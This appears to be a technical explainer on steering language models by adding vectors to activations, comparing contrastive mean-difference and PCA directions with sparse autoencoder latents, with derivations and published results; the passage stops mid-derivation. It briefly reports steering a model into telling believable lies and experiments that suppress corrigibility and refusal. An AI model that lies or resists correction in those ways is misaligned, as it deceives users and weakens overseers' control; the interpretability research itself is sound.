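# Steering language models with contrastive directions or sparse autoencoder latents

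## Two ways to find a steering direction

Steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes as it runs. It changes neither the model's trained weights, as fine-tuning does, nor the user's request, as prompting does. Usually, someone picks a vector that represents a concept, such as honesty or the Golden Gate Bridge, and adds it to the model's internal state at every step. The hard part is finding the vector, which researchers either compute from examples with and without the concept or take from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large set of directions from the model's internal states without labels. Researchers have disagreed since early 2025 about which source works better.

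### Activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them, so each token's vector is a running sum from the first layer to the last. Interpretability researchers call this sum the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, which has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model used in several steering experiments. The model uses the final value of the residual stream to compute a probability for every possible next token.

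Layers also move information between tokens, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the examples "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the token "bar", the model cannot yet tell the two meanings apart because the words that distinguish them come later. By the end of a sentence, the activation can carry much more, including the topic, the tone and what is likely to come next, and an edit there can affect all of it.

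Steering is based on the idea that a concept can correspond to a direction in this space of activations. The idea predates current language models. Arithmetic on word vectors could solve simple analogies ten years earlier, and in image generators a shift along one direction put smiles on faces. For language models, the linear representation hypothesis says that an activation extends further along a "baseball direction" when the text is about baseball. But a model must keep track of far more concepts than it has dimensions, so *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) also assumes superposition, in which the model stores concepts along directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Pushing along one direction therefore also pushes slightly along others. Both assumptions remain hypotheses, and Jørgensen and Hansen note that the linear one has its critics.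 Steering needs only one direction that changes the behaviour in question, which is a weaker requirement than either hypothesis.

### The steering edit

The standard edit is a single addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering direction, α is the steering strength and h' is the activation the next layer receives. In *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, the blogger vgel shows that steering can be added with one line of code. The model normally runs as a loop that passes the activation from layer to layer, and the new line adds the vector to the activation before the chosen layers. A negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction, so a vector for honesty can also make the model lie.

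The effect of a steering vector depends on the layer where it is added. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, added a vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL at each layer in turn. The effect grew until layer 6 and then declined. At layer 6, steering succeeded in over 90% of cases, against a baseline of about 2%. Papers also differ in which token positions they edit. Turner and colleagues edited only some of them, while Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, edited every position after the user's prompt.

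The steering strength α must be large enough to visibly change the output but small enough to keep the text coherent. vgel asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, what to tell the boss after arriving late from a party. With the honesty vector at −1.5, the model produced a believable lie about a work event. At −2, it wrote that the sky had been green and that it had been out on the moon. With a vector for psychedelic drugs, a pitch for a television show turned into a long run of the letter "o". Panickssery and colleagues found the same decline in quality using both human readers and GPT-4 as judges, and restricted α to a range in which the answers stayed readable.

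The reason is that a large α makes the activations for different tokens point in nearly the same direction. Two unrelated tokens might have activations of length 10 at right angles to each other. If αv is added to both, where v has length 1 and is at right angles to each of them, the edited activations are 78 degrees apart with α = 5, 60 degrees with α = 10, and 16 degrees with α = 50. Adding αv doesn't change the difference between the two activations, but most transformers rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it, which shrinks that difference when α is large. The later layers then receive nearly the same input at every position, unlike anything in training, and lose information about the text, including its grammar and the user's question.

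The edit also adds the same αv regardless of what h already contains. A question about the World Series, for example, has probably moved the activation towards baseball before αv is added. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) names this as a major limitation, because the behaviour after steering then depends on the context as well as on α. When two directions are compared at one fixed strength, differences in the results may be due more to the strength than to the directions.

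### A direction from contrasting examples

Suppose someone wants a model to bring baseball into every answer. The simplest way is to ask for it in the prompt, so any steering method has to be compared with prompting. Steering must get the same result without mentioning baseball in the prompt. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares two candidate sources of the steering direction v, an average over paired examples and a dictionary learned from the distribution of activations.

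The paired examples, called contrastive pairs, differ as far as possible only in the concept of interest. Turner and colleagues used a single pair, such as "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", and subtracted the second sentence's activation from the first's. Replacing weddings with baseball gives a candidate baseball vector in seconds. One pair is noisy, though, because the two sentences differ in more than their topic. Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs, each a multiple-choice question written twice with a different answer letter at the end. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. The text before the letter is identical, so it cancels in the subtraction, and averaging over many questions removes much of the remaining noise.

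That average is the mean difference. The main alternative is principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the differences vary most. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used it on sets of typically 5 to 128 examples. They asked the model to consider the amount of a concept in a passage and recorded the activation at the last token. Their method can find the line without labelled examples, but in their truthfulness tests they used a few to choose the layer and decide which end of the line meant "true".

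Both calculations are quick because the model only runs forwards over the examples. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor, and vgel about one minute. But a person must first name the concept and supply a contrast that isolates it. vgel paired "high on psychedelic drugs" with the clumsy "sober from psychedelic drugs" because plain "sober" would have mixed alcohol into the vector. Similarly, if the negative examples for a baseball vector are all about cooking, the vector will contain sport in general as well as baseball, and the model may start talking about tennis.

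### A direction from a dictionary

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on activations from a large body of unlabelled text. It learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Each entry, called a latent, has one vector that detects a pattern and another, the decoder direction, that writes the pattern back into the activation. The decoder direction usually serves as v. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

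The network is trained without any labels for baseball. If baseball occurs often enough in the text, one or more latents may come to represent it, but the latents are unnamed and may not cover every concept, so someone has to find the right one. One way is to run the model on a sentence about baseball and see which latents activate. Another is to search short descriptions of the latents, which a language model has written based on the passages that activate each one most. Jørgensen and Hansen instead use human labels, matching the latents against Stack Exchange posts that users have tagged with terms such as "baseball" and "mlb". They prefer to think of a sparse autoencoder as a set of detectors whose labels are unknown, and on that view labels are still needed after training.

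Training a dictionary takes a great deal of computation, but only once for a given model and layer. Finding a latent afterwards takes little. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (republished 2026), Templeton and colleagues count this as an advantage over older methods, which could require a new dataset for each concept. That argument was stronger when people wrote such datasets by hand. For *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate 144 examples for each concept at less than $0.00006 per example, or less than a cent per concept.

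Even when data is easy to produce, a dictionary has the advantage that it can contain a concept nobody thought to name. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responded to almost any conversation between a human and an assistant and seemed to represent dialogue and the notion of an assistant. They used a variant of steering called clamping to force the latent to a strongly negative value. When they then asked the model who it was, it answered that it was a person who was there to help. A researcher could have built contrastive pairs for this concept, but only after suspecting that the model represented it.

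### Origins

Editing activations to control text goes back at least to 2020, when one system used a separate classifier for each attribute to adjust the model's activations. In 2022 another group used gradient descent to find steering vectors, running a new search for each one. Turner and colleagues removed the need for a search in August 2023 with activation addition, which subtracts one activation from another and adds the result to a third. Zou and colleagues followed in October with representation engineering, a wider programme for reading and controlling concepts inside a model, and Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition in December. Steering with dictionary latents became widely known in May 2024, when Anthropic let anyone talk for 24 hours to *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge strongly amplified.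 It recommended that users who asked how to spend ten dollars drive across the bridge and pay the toll.

### Detecting a concept and causing it

A direction can be good at detecting baseball in a text but useless for making a model write about baseball. Detecting a concept involves measuring how far an activation extends along the direction, while steering involves moving the activation along the direction and checking whether the output changes. Zou and colleagues call these reading and control. They write that prediction accuracy shows only a correlation, and that a causal claim requires an experiment that stimulates or suppresses the direction. They also warn that what works for reading may not work for control.

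*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested both what activates a latent for programming errors and whether the latent affects the model's output. The latent responded to a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Templeton and colleagues then showed that clamping the latent changed the model's output. When they clamped it to three times its maximum on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they clamped it to minus five times the maximum on code that contained a bug, the model printed the answer that the correct program would have given.

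Latents that respond to the same word and promote similar tokens can affect a model's answers differently. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents, from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, that both respond to the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. Both were active when the researchers asked Claude for the colour of grass, but suppressing the first changed the answer to red, while suppressing the second changed nothing. The second latent turned out to concern green as a code in web design. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal value of green, suppressing this latent switched the answer to the value for blue.

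The researchers then assembled ten groups of such look-alikes, each with one effective latent, and had Claude Opus 4.7 guess which it was. When given the passages that activate each latent most, the standard evidence for what a latent means, the model scored 0.457 on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. Information about which later latents each candidate feeds into and which tokens it promotes improved the score to 0.355. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and the groups were chosen to be confusing, but the results suggest that a latent picked because its description mentions baseball may detect the topic without steering the model toward it. A mean difference carries the same risk in principle, because it also comes from activations recorded while the model reads finished examples.

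Researchers disagree about whether directions from a dictionary learned without supervision control behaviour better than a simple supervised direction. Wu and colleagues concluded in January 2025 that sparse autoencoders were not competitive for detection or steering on their benchmark. In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen published what they call a partial rebuttal. On the same benchmark, latents they had selected with labelled data came close to a standard fine-tuning method but still fell short of prompting. They used the labels to choose latents, not to learn the directions themselves. The disagreement is therefore partly about how good the directions in a dictionary are and partly about whether researchers can find the good ones.

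## Theory of directions computed from contrasting examples

The mean difference and pair PCA are both computed from contrastive pairs. The mean difference is the average shift between the two sides of a pair. Pair PCA gives the line along which the differences within pairs are largest or, in a common variant, the line along which those differences vary most from pair to pair. A short calculation predicts when the two methods give the same direction and when PCA will miss the concept. Experiments support part of this prediction, but in two sets of tests PCA steered better than the mean difference on some or most measures.

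### The mean difference and pair PCA

For pair i, let dᵢ be the activation on the example with the concept minus the activation on the example without it. In the simplest model, the concept adds the same vector μ to every activation, and everything else that differs within a pair adds noise:

dᵢ = μ + εᵢ

The noise εᵢ averages to zero over many pairs. If the baseball example happens to be slightly longer than its partner in one pair and slightly more cheerful in the next, those accidental differences go into the noise. But if the baseball example is more cheerful in nearly every pair, the cheerfulness goes into μ, and no calculation on the same pairs can remove it.

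The mean difference is the average of the dᵢ, and with enough pairs it comes close to μ. Its length is the distance between the average activation with the concept and the average without it. Changing which examples are paired together doesn't change the mean difference, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

Pair PCA instead finds the direction w, of length 1, along which the differences extend furthest. It maximises the average of (w·dᵢ)², where w·dᵢ is the extent of dᵢ along w. An average square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

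average of (w·dᵢ)² = (w·μ)² + wᵀΣw = wᵀ(μμᵀ + Σ)w

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and wᵀΣw is the variance of the noise along w. The direction that maximises this expression is the top eigenvector of μμᵀ + Σ. If the noise is equally large in all directions, the top eigenvector points along μ, and pair PCA gives the same direction as the mean difference. If the noise is much larger in one direction than in the others, pair PCA may return that direction instead.

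### The centring problem

Most textbooks and software packages include an extra first step in PCA, which subtracts the average from the data. This makes sense when the average is of no interest, but here the average difference is μ, which the pairs were written to isolate. Subtracting it leaves only the noise, so the matrix becomes Σ instead of μμᵀ + Σ. Centred PCA then returns the direction in which the differences vary most, which may have nothing to do with the concept.

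Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, illustrate the weakness of PCA with an ideal dataset in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same fixed vector. They write that the first principal component does not exist because the differences have no variance. This is true only of centred PCA, since uncentred PCA returns the direction of the fixed vector exactly.

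Randomly swapping the order within pairs solves the problem. About half of the differences then contain +μ and the other half −μ, so their average is close to zero and centring removes almost nothing. The squares (w·dᵢ)² don't depend on the sign of dᵢ, so PCA still uses μμᵀ + Σ.

Centred PCA can also find the concept without this trick if the contrast is stronger in some pairs than in others. Suppose pair i shifts the activation by aᵢμ, where aᵢ has mean 1 and variance s². The covariance of the differences is then s²μμᵀ + Σ, so the concept's contribution is proportional to s². Centred PCA would therefore work better on a dataset that mixes passing mentions of baseball with fanatical ones than on one in which every pair has the same contrast.

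### What published methods compute

Zou and colleagues do swap the order of subtraction. To find a direction for honesty, they run the model on the same statements under an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be dishonest, subtract the activations, and multiply every second difference by −1. For concepts such as truthfulness, they pair examples at random, so the order is already arbitrary. PCA cannot distinguish a direction w from −w, so they need a few labels to choose the sign.

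Toolkits that others have built on this work vary. EasySteer, by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), offers two versions of PCA. "Center PCA" subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both of its activations. This leaves +dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2, whose average is exactly zero, so centring doesn't remove μ and the result is the same as for uncentred pair PCA. "Diff PCA" applies PCA to the differences themselves, which preserves μ only if the PCA routine doesn't subtract their average first. The formula doesn't specify whether it does, and the routine in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, centres by default. EasySteer reverses the vector if the negative examples have a higher average projection on it than the positive ones.

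*Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), another Python toolkit, uses PCA on the raw differences by default and offers the mean difference as an option. Its formula for PCA is uncentred and does not determine the sign of the vector. vgel describes a single-component PCA on the positive activations minus the negative ones, but does not mention centring or the sign. The code must set the sign somewhere, because a positive strength is supposed to produce the positive behaviour. vgel built the honesty pairs by cutting about 300 factual statements off at many different lengths. The persona probably affected the activations more strongly in some of these pairs than in others, in which case even centred PCA could have found its direction.

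Published scores for "PCA" can therefore come from different calculations. Unless the paper or its code shows how the data were centred, a low score could mean that the concept has no clear direction, that the noise was too large, or that the software removed μ by centring the data before running PCA.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, one for baseball and one for something irrelevant, such as sentence length. Let μ = (2, 0), so the concept moves an activation two units along the baseball axis. Let the noise have variance 0.5 along that axis and 1 along the other, which in matrix form is Σ = diag(0.5, 1).

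Uncentred PCA compares 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 on the baseball axis with 1 on the length axis, and picks baseball. Centred PCA compares 0.5 with 1 and picks length. Steering with the centred PCA vector would change sentence length without introducing baseball, and a researcher might conclude that the model had no baseball direction.

If the variance of the noise along the length axis rises from 1 to 9, uncentred PCA also returns length, because 9 is larger than 4.5. Swapping the order within pairs doesn't help, because μ is still in the matrix but is too small. Adding more pairs doesn't help either, since it only makes the estimate of the wrong axis more precise.

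The mean difference is more accurate because averaging reduces the noise. With 144 pairs, the typical error along the length axis is √(9/144) = 0.25, so the vector would be about (2, 0.25), roughly 7 degrees from the right direction. With a single pair, as in the earliest activation addition experiments, the typical error would be 3 and the angle about 56 degrees.

The mean difference looks better in two dimensions than it would in a real model, though. GPT-2-XL's activations have 1,600 dimensions, and noise with a variance of only 1 in each would give the average of 144 pairs an error of length √(1600/144), or about 3.3. That is longer than μ, and the average would point roughly 59 degrees away from μ. It might still steer the model, because it contains all of μ and the error is spread thinly over many unrelated directions, but much of its length would come from the error.

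### Random pairs

Matched pairs require someone to write two versions of each text. Zou and colleagues report that random pairs often work well enough, which makes unlabelled text usable. Using random pairs has a drawback, however, which follows from the algebra.

Pool two equally large classes of examples, one with the concept and one without. Let μ be the difference between their average activations, and let W be the covariance within each class. Now draw two examples at random and subtract one activation from the other. Half the time both examples come from the same class and μ cancels. The other half of the time the difference contains either +μ or −μ. The ordinary variation within a class enters twice in both cases, once for each example. The average difference is zero, so centring is harmless, and PCA finds the top eigenvector of:

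2W + μμᵀ/2

Random pairing halves the concept's contribution compared with matched pairs, for which the matrix was μμᵀ + Σ. It usually increases the noise too, because two random texts have little in common for the subtraction to cancel.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that each activation has a variance of 3 along the length axis, of which 2.5 comes from the question. Matched pairs share the question, so their differences have a variance of only 2 × 0.5 = 1 along this axis, as in the first case. Differences between random pairs have a variance of 2 × 3 = 6 along the length axis and 2.5 along the baseball axis, with 0.5 from noise and 2 from the concept. PCA therefore picks the baseball axis on matched pairs, by 4.5 to 1, but the length axis on random pairs of the same texts, by 6 to 2.5.

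PCA can also work without pairs, directly on the pooled activations. Their covariance is W + μμᵀ/4, exactly half the matrix for random pairs, so the top eigenvector is the same. Random pairing therefore has no advantage over ordinary centred PCA on the pool, except through details such as normalising each difference first, as Zou and colleagues do.

Their results show signs of this problem. They note that they had far fewer examples than dimensions, and that a small fraction of runs did much worse than average because the first component had captured a superficial feature of the examples. They computed truthfulness directions in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 15 random draws of 50 exam questions and answers. The directions' accuracy on a test of common misconceptions averaged 49.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. These experiments tested reading rather than steering,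 but an axis that follows a superficial feature is unlikely to steer well either.

### In what sense the mean difference is optimal

Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the best possible steering vector under one definition of "best". They want a single vector v that, when added to each negative activation, brings it as close as possible to its positive partner. Closeness means squared distance, averaged over the pairs. With the notation for pairs, that average is:

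average of ‖dᵢ − v‖² = ‖μ − v‖² + trace(Σ)

The trace of Σ is the total variance of the noise, which does not depend on v. The other term is zero when v = μ and positive otherwise, so the mean difference gives the smallest error. The proof holds for any data with a finite mean and variance, whether or not it comes from a language model, because it restates the fact that the mean minimises squared error.

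The theorem's relevance to steering is less certain. Squared distance weights errors in all directions equally, but a model's later layers may respond strongly to some directions and ignore others. One vector could therefore bring activations closer to their targets than another vector does, yet change the output less. The theorem also covers only negative examples, whereas steering usually adds the same vector to every activation, including those that already have the concept.

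The analysis also covers a third kind of direction, the weights of a classifier trained to separate positive from negative activations. Im and Li show that if the weights start at zero, the first training step moves them exactly in the direction of the mean difference. Later steps can move them away from that direction, and the final weights do not have the right length for steering.

The drift is easiest to see when the noise on different axes is correlated. If μ is again (2, 0) and the noise within each class is normally distributed, with variance 1 on both axes and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear classifier weights the axes in the ratio 1 to −0.8. The second weight is negative because a high value on the second axis means that noise has probably raised the value on the first axis too. These weights detect the concept better than μ does, but as a steering vector they point 39 degrees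 away from μ, because they also move activations along the second axis, which the concept does not affect.

### Experiments on seven behaviours

Im and Li then compared the methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, a small Meta model, using seven sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as refusal, wealth seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They added every vector at layer 13, the best layer in their tests, and used a validation set to choose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3.

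The mean difference performed best on all seven behaviours. Averaged over the behaviours, the model gave the desired answer a probability of 71% with the mean difference, 56% with the classifier, and 53% with either pair PCA or PCA on pooled activations. When Im and Li used negative multipliers to suppress the behaviours, the average probabilities were 23% with the mean difference, 33% with the classifier, 42% with pair PCA and 45% with pooled PCA.

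Part of this gap may exist because the PCA vectors were too short to have much effect. Im and Li scaled them to length 1 and multiplied them by at most 3, while the mean difference kept its natural length. With positive multipliers, the two versions of PCA scored within half a point of each other on every behaviour, as expected if neither changed the model's answers much. With negative multipliers, they stayed within a point of each other on five behaviours, but pair PCA suppressed corrigibility and coordination with other AIs by 12 and 11 points more than pooled PCA did, so weakness cannot explain every result. On refusal, adding the pair PCA vector gave 64.5% and subtracting it gave 63.0%. Such a small difference could mean that the direction is irrelevant to refusal or that the vector was too short, and only testing a wider range of strengths could distinguish the two.

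For corrigibility, at least, the pair PCA direction itself was poor. Im and Li plotted the activations and found that the positive and negative examples were separated along a line nearly perpendicular to it. The algebra suggests a likely cause, which Im and Li did not test. In each pair, one text ends with the letter A and the other with B. If the desired answer is A in about half of the questions, about half of the differences include a step from B to A, and the rest include the reverse step. These steps cancel in the mean difference, but they are a large source of variance in PCA, much like the noisy length axis in the example.

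The open-ended results are less favourable to the mean difference. For this test, Im and Li computed new vectors from full written answers, added or subtracted them at a fixed multiplier of 1, and had GPT-4 rate the behaviour in the model's replies. The mean difference produced the largest gap in ratings between adding and subtracting on four behaviours, and the classifier did on the other three. On corrigibility, the gap was 7.58 points for the classifier and 2.28 for the mean difference. The classifier's other two results, on survival instinct and wealth seeking, are hard to interpret because GPT-4's instructions assigned high ratings to the absence of the trait.

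Xu and colleagues found no general advantage for either PCA or the mean difference. They tested EasySteer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using vectors computed from truthful and false answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, PCA raised multiple-choice accuracy from 50.6% to 62.7%, and the mean difference raised it to 56.8%. The mean difference beat PCA by 0.6 to 1.6 points on written answers from the same model and on both formats with the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B. Directions from a linear classifier came third in all four comparisons. The classifier looks weaker here than in Im and Li's open-ended tests, and PCA looks stronger than in their multiple-choice tests.

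### Sample size and reliability across inputs

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), Hao, Panda and colleagues found that returns diminished at around 80 examples. This is roughly what we would expect from averaging, because the error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many. In the two-dimensional example with the large noise, 20 pairs give an angle of about 19 degrees, 80 pairs about 10, and 320 pairs about 5. The point of diminishing returns must depend on the amount of noise and the size of μ, but the figure of 80 suggests that a mean difference from a hundred or so decent pairs is already close to the best that dataset can give.

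Adding more pairs also cannot fix a mismatch between the examples and the situation where someone uses the vector. Hao and colleagues found that steering worked reliably only on inputs similar to those used to compute the vector.

A vector that works on average can fail on many individual inputs, even when the inputs are familiar. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that the effect of one vector on older models varied greatly from input to input. For some concepts, part of the variation came from irrelevant properties such as the position of the desired answer. Vectors often carried over to new prompts, but for several concepts a reasonable change of wording made them fail.

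This variation is trace(Σ), the error that remains after the best fixed shift. If the direction of the change differs between pairs, no single vector can match them all. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by computing a new vector for every input. They ran each input under two opposing prompts, subtracted the activations and added the difference, which amounts to using dᵢ in place of μ. They found this significantly stronger than a fixed vector, but it requires extra runs of the model for each input.

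Adding a fixed vector can also damage answers that were already right. Im and Li separately examined questions where the unsteered model favoured the desired answer. For all seven behaviours, adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer, by 7 to 53 points, while the classifier direction raised it, by 1 to 12 points. They attribute the damage to the objective, which covers only the move from negative to positive. An activation that is already positive gets pushed the same distance again, into a region the examples didn't cover.

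The exact sizes of these losses are doubtful. The loss on corrigibility was 44 points, so those questions can have averaged at most 56% after steering. They could then make up no more than a third of the test set if the overall average was 86%, as reported. Yet the model got 62% to 68% of the whole test set right with the PCA vectors, which changed the score on those questions by only 1 to 3 points. The two tests may have used different multipliers. The direction of the effect is consistent across behaviours, however, so an average score can hide a large group of inputs on which steering does harm.

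### Which activations to read

All of these calculations take the activations as given. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) asked instead which text the model should read and at which token to record the activation. A common method records activations from texts that already show the behaviour. To make a model use emoji, for example, one would average the activations from answers full of emoji.

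They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, on 20 targets. These included mentioning a cat or coffee, sounding angry, refusing and talking nonsense. For each target they built vectors from 16 source texts and asked the steered model ordinary questions, such as what supports creativity. A steered answer counted as a success only if it showed the target and remained readable, so "cat cat cat" failed. The scores below are success rates averaged over the models, the kinds of target and up to five ways of turning activations into a vector, including choosing a sparse autoencoder latent.

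| Text the model read | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source of activations was a prompt containing an instruction to produce the behaviour and a question the model was about to answer, with no example of the behaviour itself. The worst was the average over finished answers. Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful activation comes from the moment before the model acts, when it is preparing the behaviour, and that an activation recorded afterwards mostly reflects what the text already contains. The distinction between causing a concept and detecting it therefore also applies to positions within a text.

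Their test with word relations shows this more clearly. When asked for the opposite of "big", for example, the model has to work out the answer before it writes "small", and has nothing left to work out afterwards. Vectors recorded just before the answer were far better at steering the model to give opposites than those recorded from text that included the answer. With emoji or an angry tone, it is harder to separate producing the behaviour from preparing to produce it, since a model halfway through an angry answer is also preparing to continue it. That may be why vectors averaged over an instruction, a question and an answer worked fairly well.

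Ye and colleagues also removed the component of the answer-based vectors that lay along a direction recorded before the answer. For vectors computed from an instruction, question and answer, success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 on Google's Gemma, and by 8 and 19 points on the other two models. The removed direction had been built for the same target, so the drop shows that the two vectors share a component that steers the model. The claim that this component represents preparation is an interpretation based on where they recorded the direction.

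The table's scores are all inflated because each is the best result over many layers and strengths, selected on the test questions. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the main comparison with settings chosen on separate questions. Directions computed from the last token before an answer still beat those computed from the average over finished answers by 20 to 29 points, depending on the model. Their automatic judge matched independent labels 87% of the time, and the main pattern held with a second judge model. They note that *Persona Vectors* (2025), which examined source texts for a few character traits, reached a different conclusion.

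The finding complicates comparisons between mean differences and sparse autoencoder latents. If an experimenter computes the mean difference from finished texts about baseball, a poor result may be due to the choice of token as much as the method. In principle, the same problem also affects contrastive activation addition, which records the activation at the answer letter of a multiple-choice question.

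Even activations recorded just before an answer contain much irrelevant information, such as the topic of the question and the opening words of the reply. To remove it, Ye and colleagues ran the model twice on the same question and half-finished answer, once with the instruction and examples of the behaviour in front and once without, and subtracted the second activation from the first. This method, which they call tail subtraction, in effect creates very closely matched pairs. For Gemma, the success rate of the mean rose from 0.601 with ordinary negative examples to 0.863 with tail subtraction.

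Ye and colleagues' results also contradict Im and Li on PCA. With ordinary negative examples, PCA beat the mean on all three models, scoring 0.769 to 0.601 on Gemma, 0.475 to 0.348 on Llama and 0.650 to 0.584 on Qwen. Ye and colleagues searched over strengths separately for each method, so an arbitrary vector length did not put PCA at a disadvantage. They also recorded no activations at answer letters, which removes one likely source of misleading variance. They describe their differences as "centered" without defining the term. If they subtracted the overall average, the algebra implies that PCA succeeded because the pairs varied in how strongly they expressed the target.

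After tail subtraction, the scores for PCA and the mean were much closer, at 0.862 and 0.863 on Gemma, 0.590 and 0.546 on Llama, and 0.770 and 0.725 on Qwen. The algebra predicts this for uncentred PCA, because closely matched pairs leave little noise in Σ, and both methods then recover μ. On all three models, tail subtraction raised either method's score by more than switching from the mean to PCA did once the tail had been subtracted.

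## Theory of directions taken from a sparse autoencoder

The directions in a sparse autoencoder are also averages of activations, but training determines which tokens enter each average, how much each token counts and what to subtract from the activations first. For a mean difference, a person chooses the examples, and each one counts equally. By the same algebra, any mean difference is a sum of decoder directions plus a remainder.

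### Encoder, decoder and training loss

A sparse autoencoder first measures how strongly each of its patterns is present in an activation h. For latent i, the measurement is:

zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ·h + βᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the encoder vector, βᵢ is a learned number, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from these values:

ĥ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

The symbol dᵢ now stands for the decoder vector of latent i, and no longer for the difference within a pair. The vector b is the same for every token. The reconstruction error is e = h − ĥ. Training adjusts all of these vectors and numbers to minimise the average of:

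‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises latent activity, so most latents are zero on most tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* includes the length of dᵢ in the penalty because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking zᵢ and lengthening dᵢ by the same factor, which leaves ĥ unchanged.

The penalty also causes shrinkage, in which active latents have values that are too small. Suppose a single latent with value z and a decoder vector of length 1 must reconstruct an activation whose component along that vector is t. With penalty weight λ, the loss is (t − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = t − λ/2, so the reconstruction falls short by λ/2. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their sparse autoencoders, which explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. Jørgensen and Hansen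 describe a different design in Gemma Scope, the open collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models that later studies use. Its latents count as active only above a learned threshold, and the penalty depends on the number of active latents, not their values.

### Why the decoder vector is the one to steer with

Suppose that baseball corresponds to the direction (1, 0) and cricket to the overlapping direction (0.6, 0.8). To measure baseball without reacting to cricket, the encoder vector must be at right angles to the cricket direction, as (1, −0.75) is. This vector gives 1 for a unit of baseball and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for a unit of cricket. It would be a poor steering vector, however, because it equals 1.56 units of baseball minus 0.94 units of cricket, whereas the decoder vector (1, 0) adds only baseball.

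The linear classifier in the previous section pointed away from the concept for the same reason. Jørgensen and Hansen take the general argument from research on brain imaging. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues accordingly detect concepts with the encoder vector and steer with the decoder vector. The argument concerns only what an activation contains, so the later layers may still not use a decoder direction, as happened with one of the two "green" latents when Claude named the colour of grass.

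### Adding and clamping

The first edit is the standard addition, with the decoder direction as the steering vector:

h' = h + αdᵢ

Clamping instead replaces zᵢ with a chosen value c, decodes, and puts the original reconstruction error back:

h' = b + cdᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼdⱼ + e

Every term except cdᵢ also appears in h = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ + e, so the formula simplifies to:

h' = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

Clamping is therefore addition with a strength that depends on the token, and the other latents cancel out of the edit. This works only because the error e is added back after decoding. Otherwise, the model would lose everything that the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, even with no latent changed.

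Clamping a latent and adding its direction have nearly the same effect when the amplification is strong. If a latent's highest value in the training data is 10, clamping it to five times that maximum adds 50dᵢ on a token where it is off and 42dᵢ on a token where it is already 8. The two edits differ more for suppression. Clamping to zero removes 8dᵢ from the second token and leaves the first unchanged, whereas adding −8dᵢ to both pushes the first token below zero along that direction. Clamping thus partly answers the objection that steering ignores what the activation already contains, but it accounts for only one direction and depends on how well the encoder measures it. Wu and colleagues use addition as their standard edit and test clamping as a variant.

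Templeton and colleagues clamped latents at every token and found that interesting results usually required values outside the range that the latent reached in the training data. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the latent's maximum in that data. At around ±100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspected that extreme values were necessary because they were changing only one latent, while ordinary text about a topic activates several related ones together.

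### What a decoder direction averages

To see what training puts into a single decoder vector, hold everything else fixed and subtract from each activation what the rest of the dictionary already explains:

r = h − b − Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼdⱼ

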